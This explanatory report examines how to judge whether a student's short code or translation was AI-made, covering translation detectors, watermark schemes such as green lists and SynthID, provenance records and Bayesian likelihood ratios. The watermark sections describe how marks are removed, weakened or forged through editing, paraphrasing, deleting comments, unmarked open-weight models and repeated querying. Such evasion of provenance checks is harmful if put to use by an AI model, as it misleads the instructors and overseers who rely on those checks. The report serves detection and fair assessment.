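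Better machine translations can also be easier to detect. Chichirau and colleagues found that a classifier trained on DeepL's output was more accurate on better translations and did worse than chance on some of the weakest systems, because it had learned to recognize good machine translation. A detector's performance therefore depends on the quality of the translations it was trained on, and an examiner needs error rates for the system the person probably used.

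### Using the source text

A detector given the source text can also take account of how closely the translation follows it. Chichirau and colleagues trained classifiers on pairs of German and English sentences. The best classifier given only the English was 65.6% accurate on the test set, and one given both languages was 72.3% accurate. If the second classifier's errors fall evenly on human and machine translations, a flag from it has a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. On whole news articles, accuracy was 81% without the source and 86% with it. For translations from Chinese, however, the English-only classifier usually did better.

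Another test compares two parallel texts to decide which is the original. Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2024), in *Machine Translation Models are Zero-Shot Detectors of Translation Direction*, use a translation model to calculate how probable each text is as a translation of the other. Translations tend to be simpler and more predictable than originals, so the more probable text is presumably the translation. One of their examples is a German sentence saying that a man has toured with a named programme since 2020. A machine translated it as "He has been on tour since 2020". The average probability per token was 0.272 for the English given the German and 0.092 for the German given the English, so the method correctly identified the German as the original. For a person's complete translation, which kept the programme's name, the probabilities were 0.145 and 0.558, so the method wrongly identified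 the English as the original.

On single sentences, the method was right for 66% of human translations and 75% of machine ones. On documents of at least ten sentences, it was right for 80% and 96%. Wastl and colleagues also applied it to a dispute over a German doctoral thesis. Critics accused the thesis's author of translating passages from an English book, but nobody could find the book in any library, which raised the suspicion that someone had forged the book to discredit the author. Across 86 pairs of passages, the method indicated that the English was translated from the German, which is consistent with forgery. The researchers still advised looking for other evidence, because the method's error rates for this language pair ranged from 5% to 21%.

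This test can show that a text is a translation, which can matter if a disclosure rule exempts translations. It can't show whether a person or a machine translated the text, and it fails on short set phrases. It misjudged every French version of the closing formula "Mit freundlichen Grüßen". Its accuracy reached the average only for texts of about 60 to 70 characters, and Dana's two sentences have 45 and 44.

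### Translating there and back

A round-trip test rests on the idea that a translation program changes its own output less than it changes other text. Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Machine-Translated Text using Back Translation*, proceed in three steps:

1. Translate the disputed text into another language and back again with Google Translate.
2. Measure how much of the wording survived, using BLEU, a score for shared words and phrases.
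3. Give these scores to a classifier, which has learned from texts of known origin.

One test translates a sentence into French and back, then uses BLEU scores to measure how closely the result matches the original. In an example from the European Parliament, the human version began "When we have finalised our proposal" and promised to "present our viewpoint to you". The round trip changed "When" to "Once", "happy" to "pleased" and "viewpoint" to "point of view", along with several other changes. In Google's translation of the same French sentence, it changed only "When" to "Once". The BLEU scores were about 0.96 for Google's sentence and 0.41 to 0.73 for the human one. On 1,200 test sentences, this method was right 75% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best earlier method.

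The test works best when the examiner uses the program that made the translation, but that program is usually unknown. Nguyen-Son, Thao and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Translated Text Detection Through Text Similarity with Round-Trip Translation*, therefore try several combinations of program and language and continue with the one that changes the text least. Their detector was 86.9% accurate on short film reviews when the right combination was one of two candidates. Training it on a single wrong combination lowered its accuracy from 90.2% to between 66.6% and 73.4%. Human raters were 53.3% accurate. The method identified the right program 93.3% of the time when choosing between Google and one other, but it can't identify a program that isn't among the candidates.

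These figures don't apply to disputes about who translated a text. The human reviews in the 2021 study were not translations, so the study did not test whether its detector can distinguish a careful human translation from a machine's.

Formulaic text creates another problem, because a standard sentence tends to come back from the round trip unchanged whoever wrote it. "You may cancel your registration at any time" may come back from Spanish unchanged simply because the phrase has a standard equivalent in both languages. Round trips have a similar limitation as a check on translation quality. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of operator manuals for farm machinery, cites work in which round-trip scores agreed well with human ratings of whole translation systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences.

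### Rerunning the suspected system

An examiner who suspects a particular program can put the Spanish notice into it and compare the result with Dana's version. This is the simplest test, and it needs no training data.

Translating the source again and comparing the results works as a test only if the program still translates as it did when the translation was made. Chichirau and colleagues happened to have German texts that Google and DeepL had translated in November 2021. When they translated the same texts again in April 2023, the new versions scored above 98 against the old ones on BLEU, where 100 means identical wording. The output of these two dedicated translation services therefore changed very little in 17 months.

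Chatbots are less predictable because they normally pick each word at random in proportion to its probability, so two runs can differ. The answer also depends on the instructions. Marmonier and colleagues found that changing how the model picks words, or asking it for improved versions, changed how literal the output was. The provider may also have replaced the model since the translation was made. The examiner should therefore run several plausible prompts many times each and record the date, the model version and every output.

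Even an exact match with a machine translation can come from the source text. In an example from Wastl and colleagues, a person and a machine translated an English sentence about missing prices into German. Their first nine words were identical, and they differed only in the second half, where the person translated "quote" as "Kostenvoranschlag" and the machine used "Angebot". An examiner with only the first half would have found that the human translation matched the machine's exactly.

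The strength of a match depends on how often people write the same thing. If half of all translators would make each of Dana's three free choices, the likelihood ratio is only 8, even when the program returns her exact notice every time.

A shared mistake is much stronger evidence. Few human translators would leave out the name of the touring programme, as the machine translation did. If a disputed text had the same omission, it would be hard to explain by the source text alone, though the translator might have copied the mistake from someone else who used the translation software.

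A mismatch doesn't clear the translator either. The program may have changed, or the translator may have used a different one or altered a word or two afterwards.

### Corrected machine translation

Many professional translators now start from machine output and correct it, a practice called post-editing. *Post-editese* (Toral, 2019) found that the machine's influence survives the correction. It compared human translations, raw machine output and post-edited output across six sets of news and subtitles. In every set, the human translations had the most varied vocabulary, the raw output had the least varied, and the post-edited texts fell in between. The share of distinct words was 1.2% to 4.8% lower in post-edited texts than in human translations, and 2.9% to 10.9% lower in raw output.

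Later work on fiction found an even closer resemblance. *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Castilho and Resende in which post-edited literary translations were closer in style to the machine output than to human translations. The same seems to happen outside translation. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited a language model's drafts to match their own style, but the results resembled other people's edited drafts more than their own unaided writing.

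Editors often leave the machine's wording alone. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), reviewers of specialised texts left 113 of 150 segments unchanged after machine translation from German into English. *DivEMT* (2022) found that the share of unchanged sentences varied with the program and the language, and was generally higher in Dutch and Italian than in Ukrainian and Vietnamese. When an editor approves a sentence without changing it, no test of the wording can show whether a person checked it.

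Differences between whole collections also don't let an examiner sort individual texts. Toral reports that in a 2017 study by Daems and colleagues, neither translation students nor a classifier built with 55 linguistic features could tell post-edited news articles from human translations.

AI help leaves more of a trace when a person translates first and a model revises. Marmonier and colleagues gave language models the human translators' first versions and asked for improvements. The models rewrote between 87% and 99% of the passages, whereas human revisers changed only about half. If Dana translated the notice herself and then asked a chatbot to check it, the text she handed in could well be in the chatbot's wording. A classifier that outputs only "human" or "machine" has no label for this case or for a machine draft that she corrected.

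### Dana's two sentences

The detector that flagged Dana's notice was built for other kinds of text, and the classifiers built for translations would do little better. Her notice has two sentences, but at 18 tokens it is much shorter than the chunks on which those classifiers improved, so their results on single sentences are the better guide. In those results, the likelihood ratios for English range from about 1.0 to 2.1. None of the test sets consists of website notices.

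The instructor can learn more by comparing Dana's translation with others of the same notice. The group's classmates have probably translated it too, and if they worked unaided, their versions would show how many people write "may", "delete" and "thirty" together. The instructor could then run the Spanish through the tools that students use. If most of the class and most of the tools made the same choices as Dana, the match is almost no evidence that she used a tool. A ratio of 8 is possible if her combination is rare among students and the tools she could have used produce it every time.

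An oddity shared by Dana's translation and a program's could suggest that Dana's was machine-made. Suppose the Spanish notice contained a typing error, "trece" (thirteen) for "treinta" (thirty), and both translations corrected it to "thirty" without comment. A classmate who knew the site's privacy rules might have made the same correction, so the instructor would have to ask whether Dana knew them. If the program and Dana instead both used an unusual phrase that no classmate used, that would need an explanation.

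More text from the same site would help the classifiers somewhat. Dana would need about 17 notices of this length to fill a 300-token chunk, and reliable records showing that she made them all the same way. Even with chunks that long, the English classifiers wrongly flagged between one in five and one in three human chunks.

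## Looking for marks and records of how the text was made

A classifier has to infer a text's origin from its wording, and two sentences of website English contain little evidence. Some AI systems also add a watermark as they write, which is a hidden statistical pattern that a matching tool can find later. Provenance records, such as signed labels on files, AI companies' logs and saved drafts, hold information about how a text was made that is separate from its wording.

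### How a watermark works

Much of the later work builds on a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) and *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) both explain it. The software acts each time the model is about to choose a token:

1. It combines the preceding token with a secret key and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
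2. The generator splits the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list's share of the vocabulary is γ (gamma), often one half.
3. The software adds a fixed amount, δ (delta), to the score of every green token, and the model then picks a token at random as usual.

Adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token by e to the power of δ. If the likely candidates divide evenly between the lists, a δ of 2.2 turns even odds into 9 to 1, and the model picks a green token 90% of the time. If the model gives one red token a 99% probability, it still picks that token about 92% of the time. A cruder version of the scheme bans red tokens outright, which can rule out a word the sentence needs.

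Readers notice nothing. Anyone with the key can redo the split at each position and count the green tokens. A person who doesn't know the key hits the green list with probability γ, so a detector compares the count with that expectation:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones, and z is the number of standard deviations by which g exceeds the count expected by chance. Puccetti (2026) gives an example with γ = 0.5 in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission. A watermarked description of a turtle had 72 green tokens out of 100, so z was (72 − 50) / 5 = 4.4. An unmarked one had 51 out of 91, so z was 1.15. The detector flags a text when z exceeds 4, which happens by chance for about one unmarked text in 30,000.

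Formulaic text gives much lower z values. Suppose the model chooses 30% of the tokens freely and makes 90% of those green, while the syntax or the source text forces the rest. Forced tokens are green half the time, whoever writes them. The detector should then find 62 green tokens in 100, with 27 among the 30 free tokens and 35 among the 70 forced ones, so z is (62 − 50) / 5 = 2.4. In 25 tokens it should find 15.5, so z is 3 / 2.5 = 1.2. About one in nine unmarked texts scores that high. At this rate, a text needs about 280 tokens to reach a z of 4.

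The 90% is also optimistic. When a writer has only two sensible options, such as "may" and "can", both fall on the same list half the time, and the watermark cannot affect the choice. About 70% of such choices are therefore green, which halves every z above.

The formula also assumes that each token's colour is independent of the others, which isn't true when code repeats itself. If a function raises the same error three times, the repeated tokens get the same colours each time, so a single chance result is counted three times. A detector can avoid this by counting each repeated sequence only once.

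### Counting only the free choices

Forced tokens add noise but no signal, so a detector works better if it ignores them. SWEET, the scheme in *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023), applies the green list only where the entropy of the model's next-token choice exceeds a threshold, and its detector counts only those positions. With the figures above, the detector counts 30 of 100 tokens, 27 of them green, which gives z = (27 − 15) / √7.5 = 4.4. A 25-token text gets a z of about 2.2, and a text needs only about 83 tokens to reach 4.

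SWEET's detector needs more information to achieve this gain. Puccetti notes that a detector for the plain scheme needs only the key and the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. SWEET's detector also has to recalculate the entropy at every position, which takes the model and the prompt that produced the text. Dana's instructor doesn't have the prompt. A provider that had saved it would probably have saved the answer too, and could look that up instead. *CODE ACROSTIC* (Lin, Xin and colleagues, 2025) marks code at places indicated by a list of cue words, which a detector could use without knowing the prompt.

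A selective scheme can't create free choices. With γ at 0.5, a text with n free tokens has a z of at most √n, so it needs at least 16 free tokens to reach 4. Dana's notice has about three, and a person would get all three green by chance one time in eight. Measured in bits of evidence, as for unmarked text, a free token that the model makes green 90% of the time contributes 0.53 bits on average. Reaching ten bits, or a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, takes 19 such tokens. Her function has roughly 100 tokens, so about one in five would have to be a free choice.

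Claude and Gemini use versions of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind that leaves forced tokens alone without needing a threshold. In Puccetti's simplified account, the model draws eight candidates for the next token from its own probabilities, and three secret lists in turn cut them to four, two and one. If one token has a 99% probability, all eight candidates are the same 92% of the time, and the lists then have no effect. If "may" and "can" each have a 50% probability, all eight are the same less than 1% of the time.

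### Tests on code and translations

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text, many users objected that this would make generated code worse. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested this objection on two models with downloadable weights, using the public SynthID-Text software. The models answered 364 programming problems ten times each, with and without the watermark, and also answered 500 open-ended questions.

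| Measure | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked programs that passed their tests | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Unmarked programs that passed | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Marked prose caught at 200 tokens (1% false positives) | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose caught at 400 tokens (1% false positives) | 59% | 56% |
| AUROC on prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| AUROC on code | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The watermark lowered correctness by three points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other. Detection in code was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.57. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would catch about 2% of marked programs at a 1% false positive rate, so a flag would only double the odds that a program was marked. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were character-for-character identical with and without the watermark. The programs were also short, and fewer than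 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens.

Nemecek and colleagues used a simple detector that averages the scores, and a trained one might do better. Stronger marks are possible, but they do more damage to the output. In an earlier study that Nemecek and colleagues cite, shifting the model's probabilities at every token made programs fail more often, and limiting the shift to high-entropy tokens recovered most of the loss. Such shifts can easily break code because, as *RoCoMark* (2026) points out, changing a single token can stop a program from compiling.

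Translations hold up better under watermarking. *MorphMark* (2025) compared several watermarks on 400 German sentences translated into English and found similar BLEU scores for all of them. The scheme in *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* (2026) marks only a model's final answer, not its preliminary reasoning. On German-to-English translation, the marked versions scored slightly higher for quality than the unmarked ones, and detection reached an AUROC of 0.87 with both models tested. On the same bell-curve assumption, the detector would catch only about a quarter of marked translations at a 1% false positive rate. A flag would then have a likelihood ratio of about 24, well above anything the translation classifiers achieved on English.

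### What editing does to a mark

The green list at each position depends on the tokens before it, so changing one token can also change the green lists at the positions that follow. With the window of four preceding tokens that Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend, one edit can randomise five positions. If a partner renames a variable that occurs six times in the 100-token function with 30 free tokens, up to 30 positions are randomised, and the selective z drops from 4.4 to about 3.1. A formatter that changes quotation marks weakens the watermark in the same way, but to a lesser extent.

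Deleting comments does more to weaken a watermark. Comments can be worded more freely than any other part of a program, and Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) lists them as a place in code where Claude's watermark can go. Lin and colleagues found that existing code watermarks lose much of their signal when someone deletes the comments, which doesn't change what the program does.

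Another family of code watermarks puts the signal in structure, by choosing between equivalent ways of writing the same operation. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) spreads a hidden message over many such choices, so that several of them encode each part of the message. On programs by GPT-4.1, robustness scores against structural edits ranged from 95.6% to 100%, except for edits that reordered the terms of an expression, where the score was 78.8%. Longer programs held the message better. On average, 2.9 choices encoded each part in GPT-4.1's solutions, compared with 1.6 in Llama-4's shorter ones. A twelve-line date check offers very few such choices.

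Having a second model rewrite the code damages the mark even more. *RoCoMark* attributes this to developers training such watermarks on artificial edits that look little like a model's rewriting. Paraphrasing also greatly weakens marks in prose, and Nemecek and colleagues report that the marks do not survive translation. If a chatbot wrote the Spanish notice and Dana translated it herself, her English would carry no mark. The theoretical paper *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) found that existing undetectable schemes for text with about one bit of entropy per token need a long block of text to survive unchanged.

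### Why the provider has to cooperate

Green-list and SynthID-style watermarks enter the text as the model picks its tokens, so only whoever runs the model can add them. Detecting them normally requires the secret key used to add them. Providers don't publish this key because anyone who had it could forge the watermark or learn how to avoid it. Structural code watermarks can be added to finished code, but if a tool also marks human-written code, its watermark shows only that the code passed through the tool.

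Whether an instructor in December 2026 can find a mark therefore depends on which company's model the student used. Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Claude models from Haiku 4.5 to Fable 5.2 as marked, though some of the older ones may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the sampling settings. The Australian Computer Society reported in August that OpenAI planned to extend its provenance signals to text but had not said when or how.

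Stellman (2026) explains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people also have no way to test for Claude's mark. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for eligible organisations, including educational ones, so Dana's university could apply. The EU Code of Practice that calls for these marks exempts text under 200 tokens, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), and both of Dana's artifacts are shorter than that.

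A positive result would show that Claude probably handled the text, but not that Claude wrote it. A translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chooses every word. A human translation that Claude revised may also carry it, since models asked to improve a text tend to rewrite nearly all of it. Anthropic expects light proofreading, however, to leave too few of the model's own words for a reliable signal. Nemecek and colleagues note that few error rates have been published for text that mixes human and model writing. Puccetti also describes an attack in which someone queries a marked model many times, learns its scheme and forges the mark on other texts.

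A negative result shows even less, because outsiders can't tell whether a mark was active. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key by asking the model to copy long numbers and then choose a fruit. A keyed watermark should make the choice depend on the digits just before it. Claude Fable 5.1 showed this dependence much more strongly than two Claude models that were unmarked at the time. But it refused 44% of the requests, and an unmarked Qwen model showed a dependence just as large. The planned test was inconclusive, though one of the two comparison models showed a similar pattern after Anthropic marked it, which favours the watermark explanation. Since even an audit of a whole model was inconclusive, an instructor can't infer much from finding no mark in twelve lines.

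Users can avoid watermarks more completely with models whose weights are downloadable. The software that picks the tokens adds the watermark, so a student who runs Mistral or DeepSeek on a home computer can leave it out. Developers can instead build a pattern into the model's weights, for example by training the model on text of which about 5% is watermarked or by adding controlled noise to some of the weights. Puccetti reports that reliably detecting these patterns takes longer texts and that further training can remove them. Finding no watermark therefore doesn't prove that someone produced a text without a model.

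### Records outside the wording

Several kinds of record could bear on how Dana's function and notice came about. They differ in who has them and in how intrusive it is to ask:

| Record | Who holds it | How it goes missing | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed file metadata | Anyone with the file | Someone copies the text out, or converts or re-saves the file | Low, unless the label names the author |
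| Provider logs | The AI company | The company deletes them, or the student used another model | High: the company stores everyone's output, and a search may expose private conversations |
| Commit trailer naming an AI tool | Everyone with a copy of the project | The author deletes the line, or the tool never adds one | Low: it discloses which tool someone used |
| Editor telemetry | The software company, employer or university | The writer works in another program | High: it captures pauses, deletions and working hours |
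| Drafts and version history | The writer, and often a shared server | The writer saves only the finished version | Moderate: it reveals abandoned attempts |
| Oral walkthrough | The panel, in notes or a recording | The panel never holds one, or waits too long | Low, though the accused person has to perform under pressure |

**Signed metadata** is a label on a file that records where the content came from. The main example is Content Credentials, an open standard from the C2PA coalition. The label contains a hash, a short code calculated from the content that changes if even one character does. The provider signs the label with a private key, and anyone can check the signature. A valid label is strong proof that the provider's system handled this exact version of the file, since forging one would require the private key. The label doesn't show what the system did. Anthropic's credentials,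 for example, record only that Claude made or processed the file.

Credentials are weak evidence in Dana's case because short text rarely stays in a file. Puccetti considers them suited to PDF, Word and web documents, but sees no practical way to attach them to a chatbot's short answers. If Dana had copied a function from a chat window into her program, no label would have come with it. Developers have tried hiding credentials in invisible characters, but simple text processing removes those characters.

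**Provider logs** are copies of everything a company's model has written. As Puccetti describes the method, the company searches its logs for texts similar to the disputed one and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold, which it sets to keep the share of human texts wrongly matched below some limit. Editing a few words doesn't defeat the search, and the log can also show which account generated the text and when. Companies don't routinely offer this service to instructors, and the EU Code treats logging as optional.

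An accurate log can also mislead. If Dana wrote the function and asked a chatbot whether it had any mistakes, the chatbot may have repeated it back with the word "correct". The log would then contain her function as model output. A reader would need the whole exchange, including her question, to see that she wrote it first.

### The VS Code attribution lines

Programmers save their work in Git, a version control system, as a series of commits. Each commit has a message, which can end with a line, called a trailer, that credits a co-author. Some AI tools add a trailer naming themselves, but anyone can type or delete that line, so its presence or absence doesn't prove who wrote the code.

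In spring 2026, Microsoft's code editor VS Code began adding the trailer "Co-authored-by: Copilot", which names GitHub's AI assistant, to many programmers' commits. TechRadar reported that it appeared even for people who hadn't used Copilot and had switched off its chat features. According to It's FOSS, one programmer threw away Copilot's suggested commit message, wrote another by hand and still found the trailer in the project's history. It's FOSS also reproduces an apology from Dmitriy Vasyura, the VS Code developer who had enabled the trailer by default. Microsoft reversed the change in version 1.119.

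First-hand evidence supports the core of these reports. *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code* is an entry in the issue tracker of 3GPP, the body that writes mobile phone standards. It is a request to correct the message of one commit, identified by number, on the grounds that VS Code added the Copilot line by accident. The entry doesn't state whether anyone had used Copilot on that commit, so the claim that the line appeared without any AI use rests on programmers quoted in the press. "Bug" is the project's word, and TechRadar considered it unclear whether Microsoft had intended the behaviour.

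An examiner should therefore check the editor's version before treating a trailer from those months as evidence. Even an accurate trailer applies to the whole commit. If Dana's commit contained the date check, a style sheet and four lines of page layout, the trailer could refer to any of them. A missing trailer means little, since removing one takes a few seconds.

### Drafts, keystrokes and explanations

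Version history shows the order in which a text was written and changed. Dana's might show a first attempt that confused the day with the month, then a failed test, a correction and finally the comments. That sequence fits a person working through the problem. A complete function that appears in a single commit could have come from a chatbot, but it could also have come from a partner or a forum post, or from a student who commits only once the code works.

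The instructor can find out how common each pattern is. If 75% of students before 2022 committed the whole function at once, a single commit has a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.75, or about 1.3, in favour of a chatbot. A gradual history can be much stronger evidence of honest work. If 25% of honest students leave one and only 1% of chatbot users would stage one, finding it multiplies the odds that the work is honest by 25. The 1% is a guess, and the true figure would rise if students learned that panels look at drafts, since a chatbot can write plausible early versions on request.

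The name and time on a Git commit come from the author's computer, and the author can set either. The shared server's record of when the commit arrived is harder to alter. Similar records for a translation include a word processor's version history and the labels that some professional translation programs keep on each sentence to show whether the translator typed it, reused it from earlier work or took it from a machine.

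Editor telemetry can record what happens between commits, including keystrokes, pastes and the AI suggestions that a programmer accepted. A record of an accepted twelve-line suggestion is direct evidence that a model wrote those lines, provided the software logged it correctly. The VS Code episode shows that such records can be wrong. A paste is ambiguous, because Dana may have drafted the function in another editor. Typing proves little on its own, since a student can retype a chatbot's answer from a phone. Universities that want this evidence have to collect it from every student before any suspicion arises.

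An oral walkthrough requires no surveillance. Dana explains why her function trims spaces before it checks the date or, while the instructor watches, changes it to accept two-digit years. If she can't, she may have forgotten, be nervous or be struggling in a second language, so the panel should ask a few classmates the same questions about their own functions. Doing it well doesn't prove she wrote the function, since she may have studied a chatbot's answer. The walkthrough is most useful when Dana gives details the panel can check elsewhere, such as the forum where she found the date format or the day a test failed.

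### Records against style for twelve lines

Style tests become less reliable as a text gets shorter, but records do not. A server entry showing that Dana's failed first version arrived on Tuesday afternoon is equally informative whether the text is one line or a thousand, and a signed label is as valid on a sentence as on a book. The reliability of records depends on who could have altered them and how firmly they connect the text to the person.

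A log match is much weaker evidence when the text is boilerplate. Suppose again that 60% of students write the same standard date check. Any large provider's logs will contain that version thousands of times, so a search would find a match whoever wrote the student's code. Even if the logs contained every answer the model had ever given, the match would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. Searching only Dana's account in the week of the assignment would make a chance match far less likely, because few honest students would have received a date check from a chatbot that week without asking for one. A match there would still not show whether she copied the answer or asked for it afterwards to compare with her own.

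That search would be the most informative and most intrusive step, and the instructor can't carry it out alone. Dana could volunteer her chat history, but an empty history wouldn't clear her, since she could have deleted a conversation or used another account. The shared server's commit records and the walkthrough would be easier to get, and both could be available the same week.

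## Turning test results into a probability

Dana's panel wants to know how probable it is that a chatbot wrote her function. Detectors and commit histories don't supply that probability. At best, each supplies a likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, does the rest:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

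Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. Odds of 2 are a probability of 2 / (1 + 2), or 67%. The calculation takes five steps:

1. State two competing hypotheses, such as "a chatbot wrote this function" and "Dana wrote it without AI".
2. Estimate the base rate among comparable texts and convert it into odds.
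3. Measure the test's recall and false positive rate on texts like the disputed one, and divide recall by the false positive rate to get the ratio for a flag.
4. Multiply the odds by the ratio.
5. Repeat with the lowest and highest plausible inputs, and report the range.

The hypotheses have to fit the rule that someone may have broken. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026) argue this in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* for scientific conferences, where most rules let reviewers write an assessment and ask a model to correct the English. A reviewer who pastes a confidential manuscript into a chatbot breaks those rules, even if they write every word of the review themselves. A detector would give a higher score to the reviewer who only had a model correct their English. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia therefore propose comparing "a permitted way of working produced this" with "a prohibited way of working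 produced this". Dana's course forbids all AI use, so having a model fix even one line is a breach.

### Screening a thousand submissions

Suppose a university runs a detector on 1,000 submissions, of which 100 are AI-made. The detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, so it flags 90 of the AI-made submissions and 45 of the 900 human ones. Of the 135 flagged submissions, 90, or two in three, are AI-made. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/9 by the likelihood ratio of 18 gives the same result, odds of 2 to 1.

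If the false positive rate were 1%, the detector would wrongly flag only 9 submissions, and 10 of every 11 flags would be right. A stricter cut-off usually lowers recall somewhat, but for the person accused, that matters less than the drop in false positives. Even if recall fell to 60%, 60 of the 69 flags would be right.

When the base rate of AI use is low, even a detector with a low false positive rate can flag more innocent people than guilty ones. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia imagine a conference with 20,000 submissions and a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate. If 5% of authors broke the conference's rule on AI use, the detector flags 800 of them and 190 who complied. If 1% did, it flags 160 of them and 198 who complied, so 55% of the people flagged are innocent. The detector's AUROC is the same in both cases.

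Some detectors barely change the odds. The translation classifiers that Yemanberhan and colleagues trained averaged 69% recall and a 65% false positive rate on English medical sentences, a likelihood ratio of 1.06. Among 1,000 translations, 100 of them by machine, such a classifier would flag 69 machine translations and 585 human ones. A flagged translation would have a 10.6% chance of being machine-made, compared with 10% before testing and 9% for an unflagged one. Quoting only the 69% recall would make the test sound usable.

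### When most code is AI-assisted

A software company has the opposite problem. Suppose 900 of its 1,000 new files are AI-assisted, and it runs the detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. The detector misses 90 of the AI-assisted files and leaves 95 of the 100 human ones unflagged. Of the 185 unflagged files, 49% are AI-assisted, so a manager who certified them all as human work would be wrong about nearly half.

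How close real code comes to 90% depends on whose code it is and what counts as AI assistance. The broadest current figure comes from GitHub's annual report on its own platform. According to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, the report found that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began with a coding agent's draft, up from 17% in March. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, and a coding agent is an AI tool that carries out programming tasks on its own. GitHub treats the 40% as a minimum because it counts only the agents it can detect.

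*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI in 17.2% of the pull requests submitted to its sample of repositories between April and June 2026. Its method can't detect chatbot use or suggestions accepted in an editor, so it would count code pasted from a chat window as human. Google's chief executive put AI's share of the company's new code at 75% in April 2026, and Microsoft's chief executive gave a figure of 20–30% for some projects a year earlier, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026). In a survey covered by EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), 1,149 people who write code or manage developers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of their 2025 code. EconoTimes notes that no one has measured the share for the whole industry.

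Taking each figure as a base rate changes the meaning of a clean result from the same detector:

| Assumed share of AI-assisted code | Based on | Chance that an unflagged file is AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | Traceable AI use, spring 2026 | 2% |
| 40% | GitHub pull requests, September 2026 | 7% |
| 75% | Google's new code, April 2026 | 24% |
| 90% | The example above | 49% |

GitHub's share more than doubled in six months, so a base rate can also go out of date within a single course.

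None of these figures suits a course that forbids AI. The share of students who use AI for anything is also unsuitable, because the hypothesis concerns a narrower act. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a study of ways to protect exercises against AI cheating, tests for sustained, unthinking copying from an assistant. It reports results at base rates of 1% and 5% and warns against inferring such rates from broader estimates of AI use.

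If the detector's error rates are known for this kind of work, an instructor can estimate the base rate from the share of the whole class that it flags:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the screening example, the detector flagged 13.5% of submissions, so the estimated share of AI-made submissions is (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 10%. This method works for a large class even though nobody knows which submissions are AI-made. It fails for the translation classifiers because their recall exceeds their false positive rate by only 0.04, so an error of one percentage point in the share flagged would shift the estimate by 25 points.

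### The range for Dana's function

Suppose the detector that flagged 3 of 150 old answers and 60 of 100 chatbot answers, a ratio of 30, also flags Dana's function. Three errors in 150 trials are compatible with an actual false positive rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 5.7%, and at 5.7% the ratio is only about 10. The instructor may only be able to place the base rate between 5% and 30%. The table gives the probability that a chatbot wrote the function for several combinations of ratio and base rate. For comparison, it includes the ratio of 2.7 that a worse detector would give and the translation classifiers' ratio of 1.06.

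| Base rate | Ratio 1.06 | Ratio 2.7 | Ratio 10 | Ratio 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 12% | 34% | 61% |
| 10% | 11% | 23% | 53% | 77% |
| 30% | 31% | 53% | 81% | 93% |

An honest report would give the probability as a range from 34% to 93% and explain that the range is wide because the base rate is uncertain and there are few old answers. The range assumes that Dana and a chatbot are the only possible authors.

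Other evidence enters by further multiplication. A gradual commit history, at the earlier estimate of 25 to 1 for honest work, divides the odds by 25. With a base rate of 10% and a ratio of 30, the probability falls from 77% to 12%. (That estimate is partly a guess, so it needs a range as well.)

Multiplying is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the author is fixed. A commit history and a detector's score probably are, since the timing of Dana's commits has little to do with her variable names. The instructor's feeling that the function "looks like ChatGPT" may not be independent of the score, because the tidy comments that prompted it may also have raised the score. If the instructor raises the base rate for Dana because of that feeling and then multiplies by the detector's ratio, the calculation may count the comments twice.

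### Validating the error rates

Every number above depends on a false positive rate measured on date checks. The test samples should also match the disputed text in language, length, date and any processing, such as running a formatter. Barlow and colleagues point out that opposing experts can challenge the choice of samples, so the examiner should record the reasons for it.

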